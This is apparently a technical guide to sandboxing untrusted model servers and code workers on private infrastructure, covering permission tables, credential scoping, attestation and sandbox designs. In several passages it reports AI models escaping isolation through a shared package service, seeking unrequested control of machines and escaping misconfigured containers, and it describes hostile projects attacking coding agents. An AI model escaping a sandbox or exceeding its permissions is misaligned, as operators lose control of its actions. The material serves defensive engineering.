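# Running untrusted model servers and sandboxed code workers on private infrastructure

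## Controllers, workers and trust boundaries

Many organisations run AI models on machines they own or rent instead of sending every request to an outside provider. Some have rules about where data may go, and some want the work to run close to their internal tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites such needs in *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, though it recommends its hosted service to most enterprises.

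The *controller* is the trusted component that assigns work, has authority to start and stop workers, and receives their results. A *worker* is an untrusted machine, virtual machine or process that does the work the controller assigns. A *model server* is a worker that loads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and answers requests with the model's output. A *code worker* runs programs or commands that a model or a user wrote.

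### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks such a system why a test in her project fails. The controller sends the model server a prompt with her question and a list of available tools. The server runs the model, which outputs only text. Part of that text names a tool and a command in an agreed format, such as a command that starts the test suite. The controller reads the output and decides whether to allow the command before it runs. If it allows the command, the controller passes it to a code worker that holds a copy of the project. The code worker runs the command and sends back whatever the command printed. The controller adds this to the prompt and calls the model server again, repeating the loop until the output contains an answer instead of another command.

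Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial system with this structure. A program called the harness acts as the controller. It calls the code worker through a single function that takes a name and an input and returns a string. It records every event in a log outside both the harness and the worker, so either can crash without losing the session. Customers can also supply their own code workers. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a worker on the customer's machine claims a job from a queue, runs each command locally and posts the result back.

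If the test suite depends on a missing library, the code worker fetches it from a package mirror, an internal copy of a public software collection. The mirror is a *supporting service*, which is any shared system that workers may contact. Other examples are caches, file stores and log collectors.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted component to a more trusted one, which must check them. The developer's question, the model's proposed command and the command's printed output each cross a trust boundary when they enter the controller. The request for a library crosses another when it enters the mirror, and this one is easy to overlook because the controller is not involved.

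*Blast radius* means everything an attacker could read, change or stop after taking over one component. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists the corresponding violations, drawn from earlier security specialists, as unauthorised release, modification and denial of use. Anthropic's first design had a large blast radius because it put the harness, the log, the code worker and the access tokens in one container. Hostile text only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose the tokens, and anyone who obtained them could open new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered issuing narrower tokens, but that would have meant assuming limits on what an increasingly capable model could do with them. They instead moved the tokens out of the code workers' reach.

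The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, explicitly includes firmware, the low-level software built into a machine. Builders try to keep this base small because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, nobody notices a mistake that opens an unwanted access path during normal use. Someone has to find it by line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small and simple design.

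### Kernels, containers, virtual machines and hypervisors

The *kernel* is the central program of an operating system. All other programs get memory, files, devices and network connections from it by making *system calls*. Saltzer and Schroeder described the simplest form of the hardware protection that underlies this arrangement. A register holds the start and length of the memory that a program may use, and the processor checks every memory reference against it. Only a supervisor program, running with a special privilege bit switched on, can change the register. A modern kernel has the supervisor's role, so a bug in how it handles a system call may give an ordinary program control of the whole machine. According to *Security Model*, part of the documentation for the open-source sandbox gVisor, such bugs are readily fixed but are also the most common form of exploit.

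A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Linux uses namespaces to give the group its own process list, network and file tree, and control groups to cap its memory and processor time. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, but they all share the machine's kernel, which leaves the workload, in gVisor's phrase, "only one system call away from host compromise". The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites a 2024 flaw in a widely used container runtime that left a reference to a host directory open, which let a crafted container reach the host's files. The runtime's developers have since patched it.

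A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program inside it sends its system calls to that kernel, and an attacker who takes over the kernel controls only the simulated computer. Control passes to the real machine only at particular events called VM exits. Each virtual machine reserves memory in advance and boots a full operating system. A *microVM* reduces this overhead by emulating very few devices.

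The *hypervisor* is the program that creates virtual machines, divides the physical processor and memory among them, and handles their exits. Support software emulates disks and network cards. Both are part of the trusted computing base for a virtual machine's isolation. Device emulation can be more complex than a simple system call, and the support programs often run without a sandbox of their own, as gVisor's developers point out. An ordinary hypervisor can also read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, so this isolation protects the host from the guest much better than the reverse.

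### Why a controller distrusts its workers

"Untrusted" covers several different problems, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

The model file may be malicious. Some formats for weights, including those built on Python's pickle format, can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. The fix is to accept only formats that store only numbers and to verify where the file came from. Even if the format is safe, someone may have trained the weights to produce bad output in certain circumstances. Format checks cannot detect this, so the controller has to treat the output as suspect.

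A model server parses requests from many people, and a flaw in its parsing code can let one of them take over the process even when the model file is safe. Patching quickly helps, and a sandbox keeps the intruder off the host. But neither protects other users whose prompts pass through the compromised process, because the attacker can still access everything the sandbox is allowed to reach. The remedy is to run a separate server for each group of users whose data must be kept from the others.

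A user may supply hostile code or data, knowingly or not. Rashidi lists two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that took effect when a user opened an unfamiliar project, before the user had agreed to trust it. One let the tool run the project's code, and the other let a malicious project extract data, including access keys. Anthropic has patched both. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants had to attack coding agents through something an outsider controls, such as a web page or a repository. Rashidi reports that they demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three target products. Code workers exist to run code of unknown quality, so running it where there is little to damage and no credential to steal is a stronger main defence than trying to filter out everything bad beforehand.

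Even without an outside attacker, the model may pursue its task by means that nobody authorised. Abhishek Bhardwaj, who builds sandboxes at OpenAI, told a conference in July 2026 that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and seek full control of a machine to do so, The Stack reported. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a shared package service to escape their isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) analyses the episode. Milder cases are more common. In one measurement in Rashidi's review, agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. Closing the routes between workers, restricting the supporting services, monitoring workers and keeping the power to stop them all help. Scanning incoming files does not, because the trouble starts with the controller's own legitimate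 request. Better model training is useful, but Rashidi observes that even a perfectly aligned model can execute a dangerous action if the surrounding system does not limit what is possible.

A sandbox can't protect a worker from an attacker who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor, because that software enforces the sandbox. The usual defense is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Even in theory, a TEE can't guarantee that the worker keeps running, because the host still schedules it and can deprive it of resources or shut it down.

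### What a sandbox does and what attestation does

A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts which files, devices, system functions and networks a program can use, which limits how a worker can affect anything outside it. The restriction is complete only if there is no route around the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives unsandboxed helper tools and unfiltered communication channels as examples of such routes.

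*Attestation* is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine started and in what configuration. The controller, or a verifier acting for it, compares the evidence with a *reference value*, the known-good measurement. If they match, the controller can decide, for example, to release a confidential model to that machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineering community's reference on the subject. It distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other machine, from trust, a choice one makes about that machine. Attestation gives the controller information about the machine's trustworthiness, and the controller then decides whether to trust it.

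In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and responses, inside a TEE so that users could verify that it had run. To simulate cheating, they altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected every alteration. But the guardrail itself recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their test data, so a valid attestation could accompany an unsafe response. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising attestation as proof of safety.

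The signed report also covers only the loaded code and initial state, as *KNOX* (2026) describes it, so it would not show that an attacker had taken over a correctly started program a minute later. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also attesting whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This would extend attestation beyond startup, but the evidence could be no better than the constraints and the monitoring behind it.

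A remote controller likewise gets no evidence from a sandbox that the sandbox is intact. For self-hosted code workers, Anthropic's *Security model* lists detecting a corrupted sandbox image on the customer's machine among the things the company cannot do.

When neither the worker nor the host is trusted, a system needs protection from both, and it matters where those protections sit. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) considers where to put the supervisor, the program that enforces an agent's permissions. The supervisor is compromised along with the host if it runs in host software, and is exposed to the agent if the two share a protected virtual machine. *Airlock* therefore gives each its own protected virtual machine and passes all the agent's file and network traffic through the supervisor's. The trusted computing base still includes the processor, its firmware and everything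 in the supervisor's virtual machine, including the kernel. *Airlock* also states that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and confinement

About fifty years ago, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers, two of which matter most for arranging these protections. *Least privilege* requires every program and user to operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. For the developer's failing test, the code worker therefore receives her project and a route to the package mirror, but not her colleagues' projects or the key to the job queue.

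*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when checks tend to lapse. They were also suspicious of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. Anthropic's job queue follows the rule in one respect, by validating a worker's key on every request. A revoked key is therefore rejected on the worker's next call.

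A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. Mistakes in such a list are easier to notice because they usually block something useful and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. Recent evidence supports this principle. One study in Rashidi's review tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from public code and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

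Permissions alone do not control what a program does with data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on his own data and wants to be certain that it passes nothing to its owner. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*. In a private AI system, the controller is the customer and the code worker runs the borrowed program. Lampson listed several ways the program could leak data. It could leave a file in the owner's directory, encode data in its bill, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program can observe. He called paths of the last kind *covert channels* because they were not intended to carry information at all.

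Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, which is a reason to destroy a code worker after each job. The simplest rule that would then suffice is total isolation, under which the program calls no other program. Lampson thought this impractical, and it is for a worker that needs libraries. He therefore offered a weaker rule, *transitivity*: if a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, that program "must also be confined". Under this rule, the package mirror must either be trustworthy enough that no worker can use it to pass data onward, which makes it part of the trusted computing base, or be confined as strictly as the worker. A mirror that can fetch from the open internet at a worker's request, and that nobody has checked for such leaks, meets neither condition.

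Covert channels are harder to control. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He expected that completely blocking the known ones, for instance by slowing a program down or generating spurious disk activity, might add a lot of overhead. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much data such channels can carry, which would add less overhead.

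## Deciding what each worker may affect

To apply least privilege, a builder has to write down which component needs which permission. The builder first lists the assets worth protecting: the model's weights, users' prompts and files, credentials, the controller, the other workers, and systems outside the cluster. The builder then lists every component, including host machines and supporting services, and makes a table with a row for each component and a column for each asset. In each cell, the builder records whether the component may read, change or stop that asset.

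Every cell starts empty. To fill one, the builder must name a job that would fail without the permission and a mechanism outside the worker that enforces the permission's limits. If no such mechanism exists, the cell should list everything the worker could do, regardless of what its designers intended.

The mechanism that limits a worker has to be outside it, because a compromised worker can bypass its own rules. For example, Anthropic's Managed Agents service lets a customer attach a read-only memory store, which holds notes that persist between an agent's sessions. The worker keeps a local copy, and its file-editing tools block edits to that copy. But Anthropic warns that a shell command in the same sandbox can change the copy, and later steps in the session then read the altered version. The original stays intact because Anthropic's servers reject the write.

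The mechanism also has to block violations, and some mechanisms only report them. A runner, the program that runs Claude Code sessions on a customer's machines, scans each project's settings for permissions that extend outside the session's workspace. According to Anthropic, it logs a violation by default and starts the session anyway. It refuses only if the operator chooses a stricter mode.

### A hypothetical cluster

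The example cluster has one controller and two eight-GPU servers. The model's weights take up 600 GB, and each server loads a full copy, which puts 75 GB on each GPU. Ten CPU hosts run 20 code workers each, 200 in all. Each worker handles one session at a time. A session is one user's task, from first request to final result. The cluster also has a package mirror and a file store that holds the weights, the users' projects and the finished results.

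| Component | Weights | Prompts and files | Credentials | Controller | Other workers | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None | Read, change: all sessions | Read, change: all sessions | Not applicable | Change, stop: all | Change: approved actions only |
| Model server | Read | Read: requests it receives | None | None | None | None |
| GPU host | Read, change, stop: one copy | Read, change, stop: that server's requests | None | None | Read, change, stop: its model server | None |
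| Code worker | None | Read, change: one session | Read: one session | None | None | None |
| CPU host | None | Read, change, stop: 20 sessions | Read: 20 sessions | None | Read, change, stop: its 20 | None |
| Package mirror | None | None | None | None | Change: all 200, through packages | Read: approved package sources |
| File store | Read, change, stop | Read, change, stop: everything stored | None | None | Change: all, through files | None |

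The mirror can't log in to any code worker, but it can change all 200 because they run the code it supplies. Both kinds of host have full power over the workers they run, because no mechanism limits that power without a trusted execution environment. A second table gives the reasons and mechanisms for the permissions that the builder can limit.

| Permission | Reason | Mechanism outside the worker |
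|---|---|---|
| Code worker changes one project | It has to edit code and run tests | The host gives it access to that session's folder only |
| Code worker reads one session's credential | It has to return results | The controller checks on every request that the credential matches the session |
| Model server reads the weights | It can't run the model without them | The file store refuses writes from the GPU servers, and a firewall stops them from sending the weights elsewhere |
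| Model server reads prompts | It has to answer them | The controller sends each server only the requests assigned to it |
| Mirror supplies packages | Tests depend on libraries | The host rejects packages whose fingerprints are not on an approved list |

### How many sessions one compromised worker exposes

Suppose an attacker takes over one code worker through hostile code in a user's project. If the sandbox holds and the worker has only its own session's credential, the attacker can reach only that session. An attacker who escapes the sandbox and takes over the host can reach all 20 sessions running there. If all the workers share a credential that can open any session, the attacker can reach all 200 sessions across the 10 hosts without escaping the sandbox. Anthropic warns that in a fixed fleet of Claude Code runners, any session's code can read a shared secret that can claim any queued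 session.

If each group of workers has its own credential, a stolen credential exposes only that group's sessions. With one credential per host, for example, it exposes 20 sessions instead of 200. Limiting exposure to one session requires both per-session credentials and a sandbox that the code can't escape.

These figures count only the sessions running at one moment. If each worker handles six sessions a day, an attacker who keeps the shared credential for a day could reach 1,200 sessions. If the controller reuses workers, an attacker who stays on one worker all day sees six sessions. Destroying the worker after each session limits that attacker to one session.

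A compromised model server can expose far more sessions than a compromised code worker. Each call to the model includes the conversation so far, so a single call to the compromised server exposes everything up to that point. If the controller picks one of the two servers at random for each call, the probability that a session has reached the compromised server after *n* calls is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. After five calls each, about 194 of the 200 sessions would have reached it. Assigning each session permanently to one server would keep the number at about 100, but the load would be less evenly balanced.

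### Fetching work from a queue or receiving it directly

How a worker gets its tasks partly determines whether it needs a credential that reaches beyond its own session. In a queue-based design, the worker opens an outbound connection to fetch tasks from a queue. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes such a design for Claude Code. A runner claims a session under a lease, which it renews each time it polls the queue. If it stops polling, the lease lapses after about 60 seconds, and the server may take several more minutes to requeue the session for another runner. The customer's firewall can refuse all inbound connections from Anthropic, which "never connects into your network". Self-hosted workers from Warp, another agent vendor, also receive tasks over outbound connections.

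The drawback of having workers poll a queue for jobs is that something on the worker's side needs a credential for the queue, and the queue has to handle requests from untrusted machines. A compromised worker could also claim jobs and keep renewing the leases without finishing anything. Polling shows only that some program is still running, so the controller needs a separate time limit for each job.

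In a push design, the controller connects to a worker and sends it a task. The worker needs no queue credential, and the controller chooses which worker gets which session. But every worker has a network port that accepts instructions, and a compromised neighbour that can reach the port may be able to send instructions too. The firewall should therefore allow only the controller to reach the port, and the worker should verify the controller's identity. The controller also needs a network route into the least trusted part of the cluster.

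Some systems combine the two. In June 2026, Anthropic documented a handler that stays idle until a message from Anthropic wakes it. The handler needs an address that Anthropic can reach, and it has to check each message's signature. The message only makes the handler fetch work from the queue, so a forged message could not deliver a task.

Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for the container-management system Kubernetes, has a guide to running Anthropic Managed Agents with a separate sandbox for each session. A dispatcher that runs no untrusted code takes a session from Anthropic's queue and connects to a waiting sandbox to assign it that session. The sandbox accepts connections only from the dispatcher, and the system deletes it after the session. The developers therefore say that a compromised sandbox can affect only one session. But the sandbox also contains a key that works for every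 session in the same environment, Anthropic's term for a group of workers that share a queue. Someone who stole the key could use it against the other sessions.

The code workers in the hypothetical cluster use a queue, but each has a credential for only one session. The controller keeps the queue-wide credential and starts a fresh worker for each session. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for Claude Code, in which the shared secret stays on a machine that never runs user code. Daytona, a sandbox provider, likewise tells customers to keep the queue key off the machines that run sessions.

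### Anthropic's division of responsibility

When two organisations run parts of the same system, each needs to know which protections the other provides. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced in May 2026 that customers could host the sandboxes while Anthropic continued to run the harness, which acts as the controller. In a later variant, the customer hosts the whole service except the model.

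| Part of the system | Anthropic hosts everything | Customer hosts the sandboxes | Customer hosts the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Sandboxes and their network rules | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
| Credentials for outside tools | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | A provider the customer chooses |

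With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic is responsible for the integrity of sessions and the work queue, keeping customers separate, and limiting the information in an agent's context. The customer has to harden the sandbox image, restrict outbound traffic, protect the keys on its machines and separate users who should not see each other's data. The customer also decides which directories a tool can reach and how long to keep logs. If a worker exits before its clean-up step, the customer has to delete the copy of any attached memory store that the worker leaves on disk.

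Anthropic can't check most of what the customer is responsible for, so the customer can't rely on it to enforce the following controls. Anthropic can't verify the sandbox image, isolate tools from each other inside the customer's sandbox, or make the customer's machines delete old data. It can detect unusual use of a key, but it can't know that the key was stolen. For Claude Code runners, Anthropic says its product also can't verify or enforce limits on outbound traffic.

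Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced the fully self-hosted service as a private beta in November. With this service, the customer's permission table needs rows for the Managed Agents server and its database. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proxy outside the sandbox attaches credentials to requests, so the agent's code never holds them. The proxy covers only supported API calls and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Pogorelec suggests checking any other service before the agent goes live.

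Even in this variant, every prompt and tool result still goes to an outside model provider, according to *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), which is based on the documentation and not on running the beta. A list of allowed hosts limits where the agent can connect, but not what the model receives. The server also never deletes sessions because of their age, so the history available to an intruder keeps growing until the customer deletes some of it. The hypothetical cluster runs its own model servers, so it doesn't send prompts to an outside provider.

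### How a permission table goes wrong

The cluster's table lists the package mirror and the file store as rows but not as columns, so there is nowhere to record what a code worker may do to them. It also omits services that builders tend to forget because they came with the network, such as DNS. Builders can find these services by starting a worker with all its outbound traffic blocked, then adding a row and a column for each service it turns out to need.

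That test doesn't reveal services that a worker can reach but doesn't need. On rented cloud machines, one of these is the metadata service, which can supply credentials for the host's identity. Anthropic warns that firewall rules for the surrounding subnet don't intercept traffic to this service. The operator has to block that traffic at the session's container and give the host's identity as few permissions as possible.

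Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose code workers save results in the file store, and the controller reads its settings from another folder there. If the store accepts the same credential for writing to both folders, a code worker can change the controller's settings and, through the controller, affect all 200 workers. Keeping the settings where no worker has write access prevents this.

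A builder can search for such combinations systematically. Whenever one component can change another, the builder adds the second component's permissions to the first one's row, and repeats this until no row grows. The result is a worst case, because changing a component's input doesn't always mean controlling it. The builder can remove an added permission by naming the check that would stop the attack.

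A Claude Code runner executes certain scripts before and after a session. If the session could edit those scripts, it would gain the permissions the runner executes them with. Anthropic therefore tells operators to make the scripts read-only to the session.

Another mistake is to trust a component or person just because they are internal. Code workers are inside the network too, so an internal database that accepts any request from a local address also accepts requests from code that a model wrote. More people may be able to submit work than the builder expects. Anthropic lets any member of a customer's organisation send a session to any of the organisation's Claude Code environments. If an administrator connects the Slack messaging service to one, anyone in that Slack workspace can by default start sessions there, even without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore advises operators to limit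 the data and credentials on the machines that run these sessions to what all of these people are allowed to read.

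## Choosing a sandbox for code workers

In the example cluster, a code worker can reach one session and its CPU host can reach 20. Only the sandbox stops hostile code in the worker from gaining the host's permissions. Sandbox designs differ mainly in how much code must be correct to prevent this, and following a single request through each design shows the difference. Suppose the developer's failing test opens a settings file in her project. The test program makes an `openat` system call with the file's path.

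### A Linux container

In a container, the call goes to the host's own kernel. The kernel first runs a *seccomp* filter, a set of rules that the sandbox installed before the program started. The filter allows or refuses a system call based on its number and the simple values passed with it. It can't check the path because it receives only the memory address of the text. A supervisor program could read the text at that address, but another thread might change it after the check and before the kernel uses it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

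The kernel then looks up the path in the container's own file tree and applies the usual file permissions. Some sandboxes add *Landlock*, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files and network ports without administrator rights. Landlock checks the file the kernel found, so an attacker can't bypass the check by changing the text of the path afterwards.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp into a sandbox for single commands that needs no container image. Landlock enforces the rules known in advance, such as which directories a command may read. Seccomp blocks risky system calls that Landlock doesn't cover and passes a few others to a supervisor. The sandbox needs Linux 6.12 or later, and it won't start on an older kernel rather than apply weaker rules. Common build tools such as Make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary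 directories. All ten checks of the policy gave the right result. But Wang and Zheng assumed a kernel without exploitable flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

A container isolates a worker only if every part of the host kernel that the worker can reach is correct, including system calls that the test itself never makes. Tightening the seccomp filter helps, but it soon breaks software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial program needs 15 system calls and cites a study in which a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224. It also cites a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, which suggests that blocking rarely used calls is worth some effort.

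Kernel flaws matter even when nobody is attacking. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs about three million sandboxes a day in a single cluster. An agent's ordinary text search once triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so such a crash should stop the other containers in the same virtual machine but leave the physical host running.

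### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process that implements Linux system calls itself. When the test calls `openat`, the Sentry intercepts the call and looks up the path in its own tables. If the file is on the host, the Sentry asks a helper process called the Gofer for it. (In some configurations the Sentry opens the file itself, within a directory that the Gofer has handed over.) The host's kernel still opens the file in the end, but the request comes from gVisor's code and not from the test program.

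An attacker must therefore first take over the Sentry, then find a flaw in the Gofer or in the limited set of system calls the host accepts from gVisor. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) still ranks gVisor's isolation below a virtual machine's, because the host's kernel handles some calls.

The extra kernel slows file and network operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where sequential file reads took 20 to 40% longer and each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. Nobody noticed the delay there, because each call to the model took between half a second and three seconds. The slowdown could be more noticeable in a test suite that reads thousands of files.

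Poor compatibility was once a strong reason to avoid gVisor, but it has improved. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on the gVisor blog, Perot and Chen (2026) ran Chrome, a GPU model server and even Docker inside it. Some problems remain. For example, Docker's tool for running groups of containers finds them by name, which doesn't work with gVisor's network code, so Perot and Chen had to assign fixed addresses.

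### Firecracker and Kata Containers

In a microVM, the system call goes to a guest kernel that serves only this worker. The guest kernel looks up the path, checks permissions and works out which blocks of its virtual disk hold the file. If it already has those blocks in memory, it doesn't need the host. Otherwise it sends a request to the virtual disk, which causes a VM exit. KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, passes control to a *virtual machine monitor*, the program that emulates the disk. The monitor reads the blocks from a file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory.

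The host never interprets the path or the guest's file system. Agache and colleagues chose this arrangement for Firecracker, Amazon's microVM monitor, because file systems are large and complex. They gave guests a plain disk instead of access to host directories.

Firecracker's isolation depends on its own code, KVM, the processor's virtualisation support, and the parts of the host kernel that Firecracker uses. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, while QEMU, the usual general-purpose monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines. Both rely on KVM, which added another 120,000. A wrapper called the jailer restricts the Firecracker process to 24 system calls and 30 device commands, in case a guest takes the process over. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in the jailer that could let a misleading file link cause it to overwrite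 a file on the host. Each Firecracker release includes a matching jailer, and operators should update the two together.

Firecracker runs ordinary Linux programs, but it can't boot Windows and it supports few kinds of device. Its disk access was also slow in the 2020 tests, at about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000, though the developers expected to improve this.

Kata Containers runs a container in a lightweight virtual machine while keeping the usual container tools. Its security depends on how the operator configures it, including the choice of virtual machine monitor. If Kata shares host directories with the guest, a helper on the host looks up the path when the guest opens a file, so the helper becomes part of the trusted computing base. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* points out that Kata uses QEMU as its monitor by default.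 Edera sells a competing product, but an operator can easily check which monitor an installation uses.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose programs can't make system calls. To open a file, a program calls a function that the runtime provides. The runtime checks that the program holds a handle to a directory and that the file's path stays inside that directory, then makes the system call.

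A WebAssembly sandbox leaves very little of the host kernel within the program's reach, but it depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code being correct. If the compiler omits a memory check, the program may read or overwrite the runtime's own memory. Running several users' programs in one process also makes it easier for one program to infer another's data from effects such as timing, which is called a side-channel attack. Using a separate process for each user reduces that risk.

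WebAssembly is incompatible with most code workers' tasks. A program and all its libraries must first be compiled to WebAssembly, and a typical project's test suite depends on compilers, shells and native libraries. Agache and colleagues rejected language-level isolation for Amazon's services because customers supply arbitrary Linux programs. WebAssembly suits small, self-contained functions, such as a data conversion that a model writes in a supported language.

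WebAssembly functions start quickly. In the tests in *Kirin* (2026), the slowest WebAssembly starts took about a fifth as long as Docker's. But the functions can run more slowly than they would in Firecracker. In a matrix multiplication test in *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025), the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime reached its limit at 2,600 requests a second, compared with 3,000 for Firecracker, because Wasmtime's compiler produced less efficient code. Compilation can also add to the startup time. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), Wasmtime's startup time varied with the complexity of the function, while Firecracker's stayed steady.

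### A separate physical machine

If each worker has its own machine, the file open goes to that machine's kernel and no other worker's code is involved. A kernel flaw then exposes only the worker that exploited it. Protection depends instead on the network rules around the machine, its firmware and remote-management hardware, and the process that wipes it between users. All software runs normally, but starting from a clean disk image takes minutes, and the example cluster would need 200 machines instead of ten.

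### What 20 workers cost on one host

Published startup times vary widely. Wang and Zheng list approximate figures for a developer's workstation, and *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a comparison by Edera's developers, gives much longer times for most of the same systems.

| Design | Startup, workstation figures | Startup, Edera's test | Fixed memory per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp only | 6 ms | Not tested | Very little |
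| Docker container | 300 ms | 0.57 s | Very little |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 0.68 s | One Sentry and one Gofer |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 2.4 s | 3 MB and a guest kernel |
| Kata Containers | Not listed | 1.9 s | Up to 131 MB and a guest kernel |

Firecracker is faster than Docker in one column and four times slower in the other, partly because "startup" can mean different things. Agache and colleagues reported less than 125 milliseconds, but they used a stripped-down guest kernel, and Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. Edera's test started Firecracker through container-management software, which adds its own overhead. A builder should time the complete path, from the controller's request to the first command's output.

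For the example cluster, even the slow startup times are acceptable. Each worker handles six sessions a day, so a host starts 120 workers a day. At 2.4 seconds each, those starts would take 288 seconds a day with Firecracker, compared with 68 with Docker. The difference is less than two seconds per session, and the controller can hide it by keeping a few workers ready. The average number of workers being started at any moment is the start rate multiplied by the startup time. If all 120 starts fall within eight hours, the average is 0.01 with Firecracker, so one or two spare workers per host would be enough outside sudden bursts.

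Starting a new microVM for every command, at 2.4 seconds each, would add eight minutes to a session with 200 commands. Landlock and seccomp would add 1.2 seconds in total. The two approaches can be combined by running each session in one microVM and each command inside it in a light process sandbox.

Agache and colleagues measured a fixed memory overhead per virtual machine of about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for a similar monitor called Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. For 20 workers, the overhead totals about 60 MB, 260 MB and 2.6 GB, respectively. If each worker has 4 GB of memory, the overhead is about 3% of that for QEMU and under 0.1% for Firecracker.

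These figures leave out the guest kernel and its caches, which take up far more memory. In *Nanvix* (2026), the same application used about ten times as much memory in a small Linux virtual machine as in one without a Linux guest. Containers would share a single cached copy of a file, but each guest keeps its own. If 20 guests each read the same 1 GB of compilers and libraries, their caches hold 20 GB, and the host may keep another copy.

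Huang and colleagues reduced peak memory use by 40.2% by letting microVMs read a shared image directly from the host's memory. Each guest still needs memory equal to 1/64 of the image's size to keep track of it. For a 16 GB image, this is 256 MB per guest, or 5 GB for 20 workers. Agache and colleagues advise against sharing files between microVMs because one guest can time its reads to learn what another has been using. Sharing therefore makes sense only among workers whose users may see each other's data.

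They also recommend turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time and can leak information between them. Turning it off halves the number of hardware threads. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, so a cluster with similar work could probably run with half the threads.

### Settings that undo the isolation

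Ordinary configuration mistakes can defeat any of these designs. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that frontier models often escaped from containers that ran in privileged mode, had writable host directories or could access the container engine. The researchers estimated that a security professional would need less than half an hour for such tasks.

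*Privileged mode* gives a container almost all of the host administrator's powers, including access to the host's devices. People often turn it on to get one tool working. It is safer to grant only the permission that the tool needs, or to move the job into a microVM. The corresponding option in gVisor is less dangerous because, as Perot and Chen explain, it grants powers over the Sentry's simulated system and none over the host.

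A *mounted host directory* lets the worker bypass the sandbox's file protections for everything in that directory. A worker with write access can change files that trusted programs on the host later run or read. A read-only mount prevents this but still exposes any keys or configuration files inside. The worker should get only a copy of one project.

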